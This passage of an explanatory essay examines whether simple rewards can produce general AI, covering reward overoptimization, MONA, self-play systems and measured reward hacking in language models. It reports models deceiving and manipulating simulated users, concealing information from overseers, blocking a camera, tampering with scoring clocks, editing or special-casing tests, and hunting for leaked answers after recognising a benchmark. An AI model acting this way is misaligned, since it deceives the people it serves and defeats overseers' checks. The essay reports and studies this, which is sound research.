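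In *Reward Function Design* (2025), a companion post, Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. He expects every such reward to eventually produce an agent that behaves well when watched and looks for chances to misbehave. Grounded rewards, as Silver and Sutton describe them, are of this type, so Byrnes distrusts the property they value most, which is that the reward comes from results in the world.

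His alternative is a reward that also depends on what the agent is thinking. He believes human social instincts work this way, since people can feel pride or guilt about things nobody else will ever know. He does not yet know how to build the equivalent. Such a reward would have the same weakness as Everitt and colleagues' proposal to reward an agent's beliefs, because the agent might learn thoughts that the reward misreads.

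Byrnes also discusses when to stop training. Each round of learning brings an agent's desires closer to its actual reward, including the reward's mistakes. Stopping early could leave the agent with a rough, harmless liking for what the designers meant, or with an aim that goes wrong in new situations. Byrnes thinks that simply halting all learning at some point is too crude. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn throughout their lives, so their agents would keep finding whatever mistakes the upper level had not yet fixed.

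### What happens when agents optimise learned rewards

Experiments with language models bear on both levels of the proposal. For the lower level, the question is how long an agent can pursue a learned reward before that reward becomes a poor guide. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of a human judge and trained smaller reward models to predict its scores. Then they optimised language models against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

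The score from the imitation kept rising. The score from the original rose, reached a peak and then fell. Let d measure how far the language model has moved from its starting behaviour (it is the square root of a standard statistical distance, the KL divergence). When the model simply wrote many answers and kept the one that the imitation liked best, the original judge's score followed

score = d(α − βd)

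where α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, which are invented values, the score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10. Under reinforcement learning the formula was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models, and ones with more training data, held up better.

In these experiments the imitation judge stayed fixed, while Silver and Sutton would keep updating the reward. The curve still gives Silver and Sutton's proposal some support, because optimising a flawed reward helped at first, and correcting it before the peak could keep the gains. But Gao and colleagues could see the peak only because they had the original judge, while the upper level in the proposal has only the user's reports.

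Later work found partial remedies. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained several reward models and combined their scores, so that a trick would have to work on all of them. This reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the models shared some of their mistakes. Another common precaution is to penalise the agent for moving far from its starting behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that errors become rare only slowly as they get larger. An agent can then get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than it was at the start. The reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, which is reassuring for chatbots but less so for some of the signals on Silver and Sutton's list. A few people earn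 vastly more income or likes than everyone else, and a paint shaker produces heavy-tailed errors.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested something close to the upper level in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversation and booking travel. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users. A booking assistant, for instance, could win approval by saying that a failed booking had gone through. In another experiment, where only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users and behaved properly with everyone else.

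That last result is a problem for the idea that signs of distress will correct a bad reward, because a manipulated user may be delighted and average satisfaction looks fine. Williams and colleagues also tried extra safety training and used other models to filter out harmful answers during training. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

The users in these experiments were simulated and gave their approval immediately. Silver and Sutton would prefer users who report later, when the trip has gone wrong or the headache has not gone away. Later reports would expose the false booking, but they would do less about an adviser who spends years making people feel better about a bad decision.

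### Limiting how far ahead the agent plans for reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They don't try to repair the reward after the agent exploits it. Instead, they stop the agent from learning plans whose payoff comes several steps later, unless an overseer sees the point of each step. An ordinary agent learns to maximise its whole return, later rewards included. A MONA agent at time t learns to maximise only

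rₜ + aₜ

where rₜ is the reward for the current step and aₜ is the overseer's approval of it. The overseer looks ahead and gives approval according to how useful the step seems likely to be.

Suppose the fitness agent could spend a week persuading the user to hand over the tracker and then attach it to the paint shaker. Ordinary training would give the persuasion some of the credit for the extra steps. Under MONA, the persuasion earns credit only if the overseer approves of it at the time. An overseer who sees no good reason for it will not approve, even without guessing what the agent plans to do with the tracker.

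Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code, then wrote the code, and was rewarded for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, so its reward went up while its code got worse. The model trained with MONA did not learn this. In the second, which involved loan applications, ordinary training taught a model to write innocent-looking text that concealed information it was not supposed to use, so that it could use the information later. In the third, a grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera and push in more boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

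MONA does not help with a trick that earns its reward in a single step, or with an overseer who approves of the wrong things. The overseer also has to judge each step before its results are known. If approval depended on the results, the reward from the paint shaker would again reinforce the persuasion.

The same feature makes the agent less capable. An agent that earns credit only for steps an overseer can appreciate will not discover a long plan that the overseer would have dismissed. Silver and Sutton complain about this limit, and the overseer's approval is a form of the prejudgement they want to leave behind. Byrnes notices that the two groups, both from DeepMind, use strikingly similar words to describe strategies that people don't understand, though Silver and Sutton present them as a benefit and the MONA group as a danger. He thinks MONA is too limiting and, with regret, agrees with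 Silver and Sutton that general intelligence probably requires long-term goals.

How much oversight limits an agent depends on the overseer. In the test-writing experiment there was little to lose, because good tests are easy to recognise. In chess, an overseer who approved only of moves that made sense to a strong human player would have kept AlphaZero from some of its best discoveries.

### Ineffable Intelligence

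Silver has since left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* describes the company's goal as making "superlearners" that go beyond human intelligence in many fields. Huang and Lin, investors in the company, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that its system will discover all knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training.

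These descriptions cover how the agents will learn but give much less information about what they will be rewarded for. That September, the company confirmed the hires to Fortune but declined to comment further (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*). The 2025 chapter and its accompanying podcast are therefore still the best guide to Silver's thinking about goals.

Dropping pre-training removes the human habits that, in Byrnes's view, make today's language models fairly safe to take at face value. It also leaves the proposal's upper level with more to do, because a reward function cannot turn "improve my fitness" into measurements unless something understands the request. The agent could learn language from experience first, but it would need some other reward while it did so. Or the designers could train the reward function on human text and let only the agent learn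 from scratch. A superhuman learner would then receive its instructions through a model of ordinary human language, and any mistake in that model would be part of its reward.

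## How far simple rewards have produced general abilities

Nobody has yet built a learner that gains general intelligence from experience alone, as Silver's company plans to do. Since 2017, however, several systems have gained striking abilities from rewards that can be stated in one sentence. How much the reward contributed to these abilities depends on what the environment required and what people put into the system before training.

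| System | Reward | Environment | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2017) | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw | Go, chess or shogi against itself | The exact rules, a search method, a network shaped to fit the board |
| Hide-and-seek agents (2019) | +1 or −1, depending on whether a seeker can see any hider; −10 for straying too far | A simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls | The positions and speeds of visible objects, ready-made actions for grabbing and locking |
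| XLand agents (2021) | 1 for every moment in which the current goal is met | Generated 3D worlds and games | A network designed around the goals, a system for choosing training tasks |
| AlphaProof (2024) | Success in proving a statement, as judged by a checking program | Formal mathematics | About 100,000 human proofs, a pre-trained language model, the checker |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Points for a correct answer and for the right layout | Questions in maths, coding and logic | A language model pre-trained on 14.8 trillion word fragments, questions with known answers |

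### Board games

AlphaZero is the clearest success. Silver and colleagues trained its chess version for nine hours, in which it played 44 million games against itself. It discovered the twelve openings that people play most often and used each of them frequently. In Go, it took eight hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, an earlier program first trained on human games. At least in these games, a reward for winning was enough to recover much of what players had worked out over centuries, without human examples.

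AlphaZero used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each game. A network trained on chess cannot play Go well, as the book *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. The reward-is-enough hypothesis predicts that a single agent will develop many abilities, whereas each AlphaZero network learned only one game.

AlphaZero also had the exact rules of each game, so before each move in training it could run 800 simulations and correctly predict the position after each sequence of moves it tried. A squirrel has no such exact model for planning a jump. Exact rules weren't essential, though, because DeepMind's later program MuZero learned its own model of the games and played them about as well.

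### Hide-and-seek

At OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, gave agents a simple reward in a physical setting. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share an arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of each game, which gives the hiders time to prepare. The reward depends on who can see whom, and no agent earns anything for touching a box or a ramp. Even so, the agents went through six strategies:

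- At first the hiders simply ran away and the seekers chased them.
- After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to push boxes together and lock them in place as a shelter.
- After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb into the shelter with a ramp.
- About 10 million games later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there.
- After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb on top of it and ride it to the shelter.
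- The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

Each new strategy gave the other team a new problem. An agent chasing a fixed target has little left to learn once it can reach that target, but here the reward became harder to earn as the opponents improved. "Reward is enough" (2021) relies on the same effect when it counts other agents as part of a rich environment.

Baker and colleagues also varied the environment while keeping the reward the same. When they randomised the arena less, fewer of the six stages appeared, and the hiders sometimes used simpler strategies, such as carrying a box as a shield. This matches the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which predicts that the same reward will produce more abilities in a richer environment. The experiment was small in scale, but few others test the prediction so directly.

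The skills did not transfer well. Baker and colleagues tested the agents on five new tasks and compared them with untrained agents and with agents that had been rewarded for exploring. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks. On a fourth, building a shelter around an object, they learned slightly more slowly than the untrained agents, although hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse. They also expect no seventh strategy to emerge in the arena.

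Box surfing exploited a flaw in the simulation, which let agents push themselves along whether or not their feet were on the ground. An agent standing on a box and gripping it could therefore move the box while riding it. Agents found other flaws in the simulated physics, and some hiders fled the arena behind a wall of boxes. The designers had already added the penalty for straying to keep the agents' behaviour within reasonable limits, so even this reward needed a correction. As evidence about ability, though, surfing supports the hypothesis, because the agents found a way to use ramps that the hiders had locked, which the designers had thought impossible.

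### XLand

DeepMind's XLand was an attempt to get abilities that do transfer. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built a generator of 3D worlds and of games to play in them. A goal in XLand combines simple facts, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "my opponent cannot see me". It can offer several options, each of which requires one or more facts to be true:

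reward = max over options ( min over the facts in that option )

The agent earns a reward of 1 at every moment when all the facts in at least one option are true, and 0 otherwise. With about 200 possible facts and three options of three facts each, there are more than 10¹⁸ different goals and more than 10³⁷ two-player games. A world of nine by nine tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts.

The agents trained on about 700,000 of these games. Stooke and colleagues then tested them on 11,746 tasks held out of training. The best agent earned some reward in 95% of them. People could not solve the other 5% either, which included tasks such as forcing an opponent to pick something up. On at least 90% of tasks, the agent reached at least 82% of a reference score, set by the best mixture of already trained agents for each game.

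It also coped with games that Stooke and colleagues designed by hand, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag. In one world the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that never occurred in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues note that this may have been insight, or luck that the agent then used well.

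They also tested how much of this came from the reward, by removing parts of the training process. One part selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that point. It kept a task only if the agent did not already score highly on it but reliably beat an agent acting at random, which itself had to do badly. Another part, for the first two generations of agents, replaced the ordinary reward with

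|rₜ − rₜ₋₁|

where rₜ is the ordinary reward at time t. This pays the agent for meeting its goal and then for undoing it, over and over, so it learns to change things in its surroundings. With the full method, an agent starting from nothing learned to earn some reward in 84% of the test tasks. Without these aids it learned nothing useful.

XLand is a problem for the trial-and-error conjecture because an ordinary learner failed there despite a rich environment and a simple reward. Most tasks in a huge space are either too hard to give any reward or too easy to teach anything, so a person or another system has to find the useful ones. This does not refute the conjecture, because Silver and colleagues said in 2021 that some learners would fail in some environments, and a system that picks tasks by measuring the agent's own progress still contains no human demonstrations. But it shows that the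 learning method needed a great deal of design work.

The agent's generality is also limited. All the tasks share the same physics, controls, object shapes and goal format. Each game lasts two minutes, so agents have no reason to store resources for the long term, and language is of no use. XLand also uses a vast number of rewards, one for each goal, whereas "Reward is enough" claims that a single reward can be enough.

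### Answers that a program can check

Most intellectual work, unlike a game, has no built-in score. Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions, because a program can often check the result. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They began with a language model that had learned only to predict text, and gave it no examples of how to reason. They rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer in separate, labelled parts.

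For every question, the model writes 16 answers, and training compares them with one another:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If all 16 have the right layout and four are correct, each correct answer has an A of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 still have the right layout but none is correct, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

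On a difficult American competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work, try other approaches and go back over earlier steps, often after writing the word "wait". The reward did not specify any of these habits. They developed because they led to correct answers, much as "Reward is enough" (2021) proposes that perception and planning develop.

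Training on human examples sometimes lowered performance. When the team trained a successor on a few thousand examples of more readable reasoning, the score on the same competition fell from 77.9% to 59% and recovered only with further training. The team attributes the drop to the small number of examples.

R1-Zero improved only at what the reward measured. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and scored only 46.6% on a test of following instructions. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 83.3% after training that included human examples and learned judgements of helpfulness. Guo and colleagues say that large-scale reinforcement learning remains an open problem for tasks such as writing, where no reliable check exists. R1-Zero therefore counts against the idea that almost any reward leads to much the same abilities, at least in an environment as simple as a list of exam questions.

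The team also tried AlphaZero's method of searching through possible continuations, but gave it up. A chess player chooses among a few dozen moves, while text can continue in far more ways, and the team could not train a model to reliably estimate how well a half-finished answer was going. AlphaZero's success therefore came partly from the limited number of moves available in its games.

AlphaProof combined AlphaZero's algorithm with a language model to write proofs in a formal language, where every step has to be valid. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. As Silver and Sutton stress, AlphaProof generated most of its proofs itself, so it did much more than imitate human ones. But people had built the proof checker and posed the original problems. Without the human proofs and the language model,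 AlphaProof would have begun by producing nonsense that the checker rejected, and would have had very few successes to learn from.

### What the human text contributed

It is unclear whether reward created the abilities of R1-Zero and AlphaProof or brought out ones they had already learned from human text. R1-Zero's pre-training data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, which Guo and colleagues say allowed it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to choose among. Some of the web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

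R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during its reinforcement learning. Even if every answer had run to the maximum length, together they would have come to less than 2% of the 14.8 trillion word fragments used in its pre-training.

The method's failures support the same conclusion. It brought no meaningful improvement to two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion adjustable parameters. The reward and the questions were the same, but the small models lapsed into repetition as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved a great deal. A 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics also improved, and it came out before the first commercial reasoning models, so it could not have copied their reasoning from the web. Its improvement suggests that a small model needs the right human text before the reward can help.

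*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities, and found that the original models could already produce the trained models' solutions. Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable, but it often narrowed the range of problems they could solve given many attempts. Learning from a stronger model's answers widened that range.

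A hypothetical example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 of every 100 attempts, and training raises this to 60 in 100. The trained model looks far more capable if each model gets only one attempt. But with 500 attempts, the original model would have a better than 99% chance of solving the problem at least once, so it could already find the solution before training.

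A language model assigns some probability, however small, to almost any text, so the fact that the original model can produce a correct answer is weak evidence that training added no new ability. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will find the whole proof about once in ten billion attempts, which in practice is never. If training raises the success rate to 90% per step, the model will find the proof about 35% of the time. It would be misleading to say that this training only sharpened an existing ability.

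A model that succeeds once in ten billion attempts will almost never earn the reward that would improve it. Easier problems can help by teaching the steps separately. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a planned order can take a model beyond its starting abilities. XLand's system for choosing tasks did the same for agents trained from scratch. Language models have improved greatly since 2025, but their developers have changed the pre-training, the data and the reinforcement learning together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

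The cautious conclusion for the reward-is-enough hypothesis is that reinforcement learning can extend abilities that a model first learned from human text, sometimes a long way. Experiments with pre-trained models cannot establish whether a reward could have produced those initial abilities.

### Evolution as an existence proof

Defenders can reply that general intelligence has already appeared once without human text to learn from. "Reward Is Enough" (2021) treats reproductive success as evolution's reward, and on that reading a simple reward in a rich environment was enough to produce animals that speak and do mathematics.

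The evolution of human intelligence is a good argument that simple rewards can produce general abilities, but it is weak evidence of how likely they are to do so. Only creatures that can reason can ask why reasoning evolved, so they will always find that it evolved at least once, however rare that is. Of the millions of species alive today, only humans have language in the full sense.

Evolution also took over three billion years and an enormous number of organisms. The hide-and-seek agents needed hundreds of millions of games to progress from running away to locking boxes in place, in an arena with at most nine boxes. Simulations can run faster than nature, and better algorithms can learn from less experience, but nobody knows whether that is enough to make up for evolution's far greater scale.

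It is also unclear what the reward itself contributed. Natural selection gives animals no explicit score, and the number of offspring that counts as success depends on how well an animal's rivals do. This feature of evolution inspired Baker and colleagues, who attribute much of life's complexity to organisms competing and adapting to one another. Their own results suggest some support for this view. The 2021 paper's hypothesis can accommodate the point, but a designer who wanted to repeat evolution's success would have to supply the competitors as well as the reward.

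No single animal went through the whole process that produced human intelligence. A child inherits a brain shaped by evolution, then learns from parents, teachers and books. Someone who grew up alone would not work out calculus. Human science came from societies that passed on their discoveries over thousands of years. If human intelligence is the precedent, it supports the idea that a population of agents could develop intelligence from scratch more than the idea that one agent could do so in its lifetime. It also makes learning from human text seem less like cheating, since people do it too.

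Evolution is a poor model for designers who want to choose an agent's goals. It selected people for reproduction, but they invented contraception, which would make no sense if they had inherited reproduction as their aim.

### Sutton's view of language models

Sutton does not think language models are on the way to general intelligence. In a September 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that they learn to mimic people, so they predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. In his view they lack a real goal, and without one no action is right or wrong and they have nothing to learn from when things go badly. He also doubts that a language model is a good base on which to add learning from experience. He expects that approach to lose to methods that make better use of growing computing power, as earlier AI methods built on human knowledge did after initial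 success.

His host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that models trained on mathematics problems do have a goal, getting the right answer. Sutton replied that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is calculation, while the physical world has to be learned from experience. He would rather understand a squirrel, and thinks that doing so would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence, with language as a thin layer on top.

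Sutton's reply limits what R1-Zero and AlphaProof can show about the hypothesis, although his 2025 chapter with Silver praises AlphaProof. The reply is a weaker argument against language models in general. Predicting what people will write about the world requires some knowledge of the world, and a model that runs code and reads the error messages is learning what happens as well as what people say.

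### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company intends to remove the human text altogether. Kahn (2026) first reported its founding in January 2026, in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. The London-based company later raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation, according to *DeepMind’s David Silver just raised $1.1B to build an AI*.

In June 2026 Ineffable Intelligence chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). The deal gives it access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, called the company an "anti-LLM" (large language model) developer.

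In September Ineffable Intelligence gave six senior recruits the title of cofounder, though Constantin (2026) pointed out in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that none of them had founded the company. Kahn names Wojciech Czarnecki, who worked on XLand, as one of the six. The company has therefore hired someone who knows first-hand how ordinary reinforcement learning failed in a rich environment and what it took to make it work.

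If the plan succeeds, it will be the strongest evidence yet for the reward-is-enough hypothesis. A system that developed language, or something like it, with no human examples would settle the doubt about R1-Zero and AlphaProof. Its investors Huang and Lin go further and imagine the system rediscovering language, science and mathematics and then surpassing them. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the cause could be the learning algorithm, the amount of computing power or the environment.

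Even a success would need close inspection. Huang and Lin describe the agent as learning in "a world built to teach it", and the people who build that world could put a good deal of human knowledge into it through their choice of tasks and the order in which the agent meets them. If the world included characters that spoke with the help of a language model, the agent would again be learning from human text, though indirectly. The cleanest result would be agents that began to talk in a world with other learners but no human speech.

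By early December 2026 the company had announced funding, computers and staff but, as far as the public record shows, had published no experimental results that bear on the hypothesis.

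## Evidence on how agents exploit imperfect rewards

An agent that can learn to ride a box into a locked shelter can also find ways to earn reward that its designers did not want. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any simplified reward makes this possible. Their theorem does not show how often it happens, or whether it becomes more or less common as agents and environments grow more sophisticated. Most evidence on those questions dates from 2025 and 2026.

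### A boat race and a motorway

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent playing the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent drove in circles in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets every time they reappeared, and scored on average 20% more than human players.

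In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different strengths on the same flawed rewards to see how exploitation changes with strength. They used four simulations, in which the agent controlled cars on a busy road, set a city's COVID restrictions, played the Atari game Riverraid, or gave insulin to a diabetic patient. They wrote nine proxy rewards for training and scored the trained agents on the true reward. Their main measure of strength was the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

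In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge a car from the slip road into the traffic, which slowed the other drivers a little. Larger networks learned to park the car on the slip road. In an example with invented numbers, ten cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all eleven travel at 20 metres per second. If it stays parked, the other ten travel at 25, and the average is 10 × 25 / 11, or about 22.7. Parking therefore earns a higher reward, even though the parked car never completes its journey.

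Under five of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues tested, the true reward fell as the agents grew stronger. In four of those five it fell suddenly, when the network passed a certain size and the agent's behavior changed, so tests on smaller networks would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, but every detector performed close to chance on at least one task. The proxies had looked reasonable, since in most cases they correlated strongly with the true reward.

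Two of the five drops in true reward depend on how Pan and colleagues defined that reward. The larger insulin networks reduced the patient's health risk further, but they scored worse because they used more insulin and the true reward was based on the cost of treatment. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions sooner, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it lost points because early restrictions are politically unpopular. Some patients and officials would prefer the larger networks, so the traffic cases are more convincing.

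The flawed reward did no harm in some other cases. When Pan and colleagues rewarded the Riverraid agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and earned more of the ordinary game score because they passed more checkpoints. Some agents did find a bug that held the plane still while the game ran on. So a stronger agent does not always do worse at what its designers wanted. Pan and colleagues also kept each simulation the same while the agents improved, so their results give little evidence about richer environments.

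### Tests that no honest program can pass

Language models have made this a practical problem. Companies train them on coding tasks that a program scores, and a model that can write and run code can often interfere with the scoring. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that leading models such as OpenAI's o3 were cheating on its research engineering tasks in increasingly sophisticated ways. In some cases models tampered with the clock used for scoring, and in others they found leaked solutions or copied the grader's answers.

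Counting how often agents exploit rewards usually means reading long records by hand and judging what counts as a shortcut. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests for ordinary coding tasks to contradict the written specification. If the correct answer was 2, the altered test might require 3, or one test might require 2 and another 3 for the same input. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, and gave them up to ten submissions, with feedback on each failure. A model could pass only by cheating, so the pass rate measures how often the models cheated.

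ImpossibleBench tests whether coding models cheat by giving them tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. It has 349 tasks based on faults in real software projects and 103 based on programming puzzles. When a single test was altered, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software tasks but only 2.9% of the puzzles. Models edited the tests, wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, or changed how the program decided whether two values were equal.

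The gap between 76% on the software projects and 2.9% on the puzzles is some of the best evidence on how richer environments affect cheating. A model could only submit an answer to a puzzle, but in the software projects it could run commands, edit files and explore a large body of code, which gave it more ways to do the work and to cheat. Giving models more tools on the software tasks raised both their honest success and their cheating. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets also require different kinds of programming.

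More capable models generally cheated more. The exception was Anthropic's Claude family, whose newer members cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Instructions also mattered a great deal, as the rates on software tasks with contradictory tests show:

| Model | Strict instructions | Looser instructions | Strict instructions, with an option to stop and ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 66% | 9% |
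| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% | Much smaller reduction |
| o3 | 49% | – | 12% |

Instructions had an even larger effect on the puzzles. When the prompt asked for a function that met the specification and forbade only editing the tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time. When it told them to stop and report faulty tests, the rates fell to 1% and 33%. Some of the cheating may therefore reflect a wrong guess about whether the user cared more about the specification or the tests. But the strict prompt left little doubt about this, and about half the software attempts by these three models still ended in cheating. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, a later Anthropic agent, which METR tested in 2026, also exploited a loophole although its instructions ruled out cheating and workarounds.

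Zhong and colleagues also tested changes to the environment. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but it also lowered the models' scores on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped models from editing the tests, but models could still cheat in other ways. Across all the models, allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised honest success on the original software tasks from 80% to 83%, and raised cheating on the impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

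A richer environment might at least contain more people who notice bad behaviour. Zhong and colleagues tested a version of this idea by asking two Claude models to read the records and flag cheating. They caught 86% to 89% of it in the puzzles but only 42% to 65% in the software projects. Cheating was also more common in the software projects, which were the more complex setting. In some of the cases they missed, the cheating model had given a plausible reason for its change, such as keeping the program compatible with older versions.

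### Whether reinforcement learning causes it

Comparing GPT-5 with a weaker model does not isolate the effect of rewards, because the two differ in many other ways. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason. In each of the paper's eight settings, a model could score well by doing something its users would not want, and only three settings involved coding.

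In one setting, for example, a model had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing. It knew that a program would check only that every summary existed and had the right format. A model that invented a summary without mentioning the missing article counted as gaming the task. In another, the model served customers and was supposed to end every conversation with a link for rating its work. The measure there was

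max(0, share of angry customers not sent the link − share of friendly customers not sent it)

so a model that left out the link for 50% of angry customers and 20% of friendly ones would score 30%. This method does not need to read the model's motives from its words, though a model might also forget the link more often in a difficult conversation.

In all four pairs of models, the version with more reinforcement learning gamed the tasks more often, with relative increases ranging from 32% to 170%. DeepSeek-R1 gamed tasks 56% more often than the model it was trained from. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the models' training on coding and mathematics.

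Part of the increase reflects ability, because some of the earlier models, like the weak kitchen robot, could not get far enough in the harder settings to exploit them. Letting a model reason longer had a smaller effect. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this way gamed more at high effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error, and each model gamed less in at least one setting.

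Ability was not the only influence. Among the leading commercial models in the study, xAI's Grok 4 gamed the most and two Claude models the least, and nothing suggests that ability explains that order. Developers' training choices probably do, but the companies do not publish enough about their training for outsiders to check.

Teaching a model good values first may not be enough to counter a reward for hacking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave a small open model from OpenAI character training, which is meant to instil particular rules or values, and then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments known to be exploitable. The character training did not prevent reward hacking on ImpossibleBench tasks that the model had not trained on. Because the training environments were hackable by design, the experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary training.

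### Attempts where cheating cannot succeed

A low rate of successful cheating may only mean that the loopholes are closed. To find out what models try, Gui (2026) sealed the environment and counted attempts to cheat in *Coding or Cheating?*. Gui had the idea after noticing models searching for the answers while building training tasks.

The test used 20 bugs from three large projects: Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. In training, a model usually earns its reward when its fix passes hidden tests. The easiest way to get such a fix is often to find the one the project's programmers eventually wrote. Gui removed every later version of the code, cut off the internet and let the models only read files. Nine models then attempted each task three times. Gui classed an action as hacking if the model looked for information from after the bug, or for the answer itself, and graded it by how far the search went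 beyond an engineer's normal reach. Routine browsing of the project's history and remembering a fix from earlier training did not count.

Nearly every model searched for an existing answer on some tasks. Models usually tried to solve the task honestly first and started searching when they got stuck. They looked for later versions of the project, then for deleted records, and finally searched the whole disk for another copy of the code or the hidden tests. During one run, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere on the machine. It searched, found nothing, and went back to the task.

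MiniMax M3.1 Flash made suspicious searches on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on four. Excluding searches that Gui regards as ordinary engineering, K3's predecessor, Kimi K2.7, made none on those ten tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 made none on any of the 20 tasks. Gui did not test OpenAI's GPT models.

Gui's definition of cheating is open to question. A programmer fixing a bug at work should check whether someone has already fixed it, and the same search is cheating only if the task is meant to test the model's own reasoning. The V4.1 Flash case is more troubling because the model had recognised the test. Gui also counts a model as having searched if it did so in any of its three runs, which does not distinguish models that search occasionally from those that search habitually.

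Gui thinks the models learned this searching as a shortcut in training environments that leaked the answers. Models from different companies use similar search commands, which makes this plausible, but Gui did not observe their training. If Gui is right, closing the loopholes later does not remove the habit. Gui cites a report from the coding company Cursor that most of one leading model's successes came from recovering existing fixes. According to the report, the model's score fell substantially once it could no longer access those fixes, a change that made the score more accurate but left the model itself the same.

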